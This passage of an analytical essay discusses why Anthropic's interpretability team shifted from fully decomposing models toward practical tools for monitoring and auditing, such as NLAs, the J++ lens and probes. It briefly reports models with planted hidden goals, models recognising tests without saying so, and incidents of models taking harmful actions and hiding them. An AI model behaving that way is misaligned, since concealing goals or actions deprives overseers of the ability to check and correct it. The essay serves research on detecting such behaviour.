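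Investigating a failure requires much less of a tool than guaranteeing safety does. Investigators know that something went wrong and roughly when, and they have the full record of what the model read and wrote. They can form a guess, then test it by changing an activation at the relevant moment and running the model again. An incomplete dictionary or an unreliable description may be enough, because a correct lead is useful even if it comes with several wrong ones. For example, NLA descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's stray Russian replies.

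The team's new directions follow from these needs: monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic science on model cognition and generalisation. Generalisation here means how training on some examples changes behaviour in situations the examples don't cover. In the Haiku model with the planted goal, for example, training on 47 supposed biases of reward models also changed behaviour on the other five. Developers who could predict such effects would have less need to search for hidden goals afterwards.

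Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that such monitoring might use. The original lens gives every position in its average equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version, called the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate average for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words. In the team's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It still gives one fixed matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly.

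### Whether anyone gave up on the list

In his account of the shift, Lindsey describes the full decomposition of models as "historically, the primary focus" of the team, which means only that something else now comes first. He doesn't call it a mistake there or say the team has shown it to be impossible.

In the statements from 2023 to 2026 described here, Anthropic never explicitly renounced the aim of listing every feature. It came closest in January 2024, when it remarked that features might be just a useful abstraction, and a few months later, when it judged that extracting all of Sonnet's features was untenable with existing methods. Amodei still described the search for more features as ongoing in 2025. Feature research also continued after the shift began. In May 2026 Anthropic published the work on which of several similar features will steer a model, and in June, when it introduced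 turn-averaged autoencoders, it called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

But neither project would bring a dictionary closer to completeness. So Anthropic kept using features, but the 2022 argument for a complete list of them seems to have dropped out of its plans without a formal announcement.

### Three explanations for the change

One explanation is that fully decomposing a model proved harder than the team had hoped. The older documents support this well. The team found no sign of a natural number of features, its largest dictionary missed many of London's boroughs, and its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives this account of the whole field. According to the post, researchers gave up on finding one true technique because, by 2024–2025, different teams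 were getting different maps of the same model, features had turned out vaguer than they first seemed, and attempts to use them for jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

An outside observer gave this account, and the reasons Lindsey puts first concern safety work rather than a failure of decomposition. The account also doesn't explain the timing, since Anthropic knew about most of these problems by the summer of 2024 and responded with an even more ambitious project, the attribution graphs of 2025.

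The timing fits better with Lindsey's explanation that urgent safety needs and less readable chains of thought changed what was worth doing. The company's other actions independently support this explanation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, days before the update, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run models. The company was also checking how significant new algorithms would affect monitorability before using them in training. The interpretability team's shift looks much like these changes, which had nothing to do with whether dictionary learning worked. Still, a team that had lost faith in its old program would have good reason to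 describe the change as a response to new needs, so its stated reasons are weaker evidence than the company's actions.

The remaining explanation is that coarser tools achieved more for the same effort. Lindsey mentioned studying cognition "at different levels of abstraction", which is consistent with this, but did not compare the tools. The results are stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the descriptions helped diagnose real problems. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview used an even simpler tool, a linear probe for whether the model recognised a test, which gave rates between 8% and 17%.

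Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change and explicitly justified it by results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that choosing problems for their practical importance has "already shown itself to be more promising". Its motivating example is an Anthropic experiment in which Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a case where more elaborate methods were useless but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked. He also says he didn't learn much from his team's work on sparse autoencoders in early 2024, when it was improving measures of reconstruction that he considered mediocre. He has since stopped asking whether the team is on track to a complete decomposition.

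Nobody in these examples measured results against the hours of research they took. In one of Anthropic's own tests, on the AuditBench collection of models with planted behaviours, the auditing agent did best with tools that need only a model's inputs and outputs, without access to its internals. The case for coarse tools is strongest where a model's text is likely to mislead, such as when the model recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

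These explanations are probably all partly true. Safety needs best explain why the team changed course in 2026. The slow progress of decomposition helps explain why the long-term program lost priority, since a method that already produced dependable audits would have met the new needs. Once the team needed results within 18 months, tools that could give a partial answer quickly had a clear advantage.

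### What the change suggests about inner alignment

The pessimistic view is that developers will have to deploy very capable models without being able to rule out that those models learned the wrong goals. Anthropic had some of the field's most experienced researchers, full access to its own models and a strong belief in the long-term program. If even this team put complete understanding second, other groups seem unlikely to achieve it soon. And if a model's written reasoning also becomes less informative, developers will lose one way of checking its goals before they have a good replacement.

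That is a serious problem, but it concerns how hard inner alignment is to verify rather than how hard it is to achieve. A model could have exactly the goals its developers intended even if no one can prove it. The incidents Lindsey cites are more direct evidence about achieving alignment, because they show that training has produced models that sometimes take harmful actions and try to hide them. But an exploit during a badly set up task and a stable hidden goal can look alike from the outside, so the company wants to investigate the causes.

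The team's decision by itself should not change anyone's estimate by much. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that full decomposition is hopeless, and that Anthropic would have shifted its priorities with 90% probability if it were. If decomposition is possible but slow, the pressures of 2026 might still have produced the same shift with 60% probability. After learning of the shift, the chance that decomposition is hopeless becomes

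(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

The more convincing the outside pressures are, the less the decision reveals about the science.

Those who attribute the change mainly to time pressure can cite Amodei's essay, which described a race between interpretability and model capabilities. He thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before the brain scan he was willing to bet on. He argued that a lead of one or two years over China could decide whether a working scan existed in time. The six-week delay of late 2026 is short by comparison. Amodei called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it is about 2% of five years, the lower end of his estimate for interpretability. If time is the main constraint, inner alignment may be solvable, but not before developers need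 the solution, and slowing development would help more than any choice of research program.

The case for continuing the ambitious program became stronger two months before Lindsey's update, when Cammarata argued that most neurons are already readable. If he is right, researchers can avoid much of the expense and error of training dictionaries. *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions, quotes OpenAI employees who expected the essay to turn alignment into a "normal science", while interpretability researchers such as Leo Gao were much calmer. The survey concludes that the work makes some tasks look easier but does not show that interpretability will soon be solved. That seems fair, and even a modest fall in expected cost can keep a long project worth funding.

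*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay that starts from Cammarata's claim, compares the field to the study of steam engines, which people built and used before thermodynamics could explain them. With a comparable science of neural networks, engineers could turn down the parts of a model involved in cheating or deception and watch for trouble continuously while the model is in use. The comparison also suggests that this science could take a long time to develop, since Sadi Carnot published the theory that founded thermodynamics in 1824, 112 years after Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712.

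A more practical argument for the long-term work is that the newer tools depend on it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the planted goal in Haiku, they placed their NLA at a layer where earlier feature research had found a representation of reward-model bias. They also checked NLA descriptions with other interpretability methods, because a fluent description can be false. If nobody continues the slower research into how models represent and use information, auditors will have fewer ways to choose where to look or to tell when a description is wrong.
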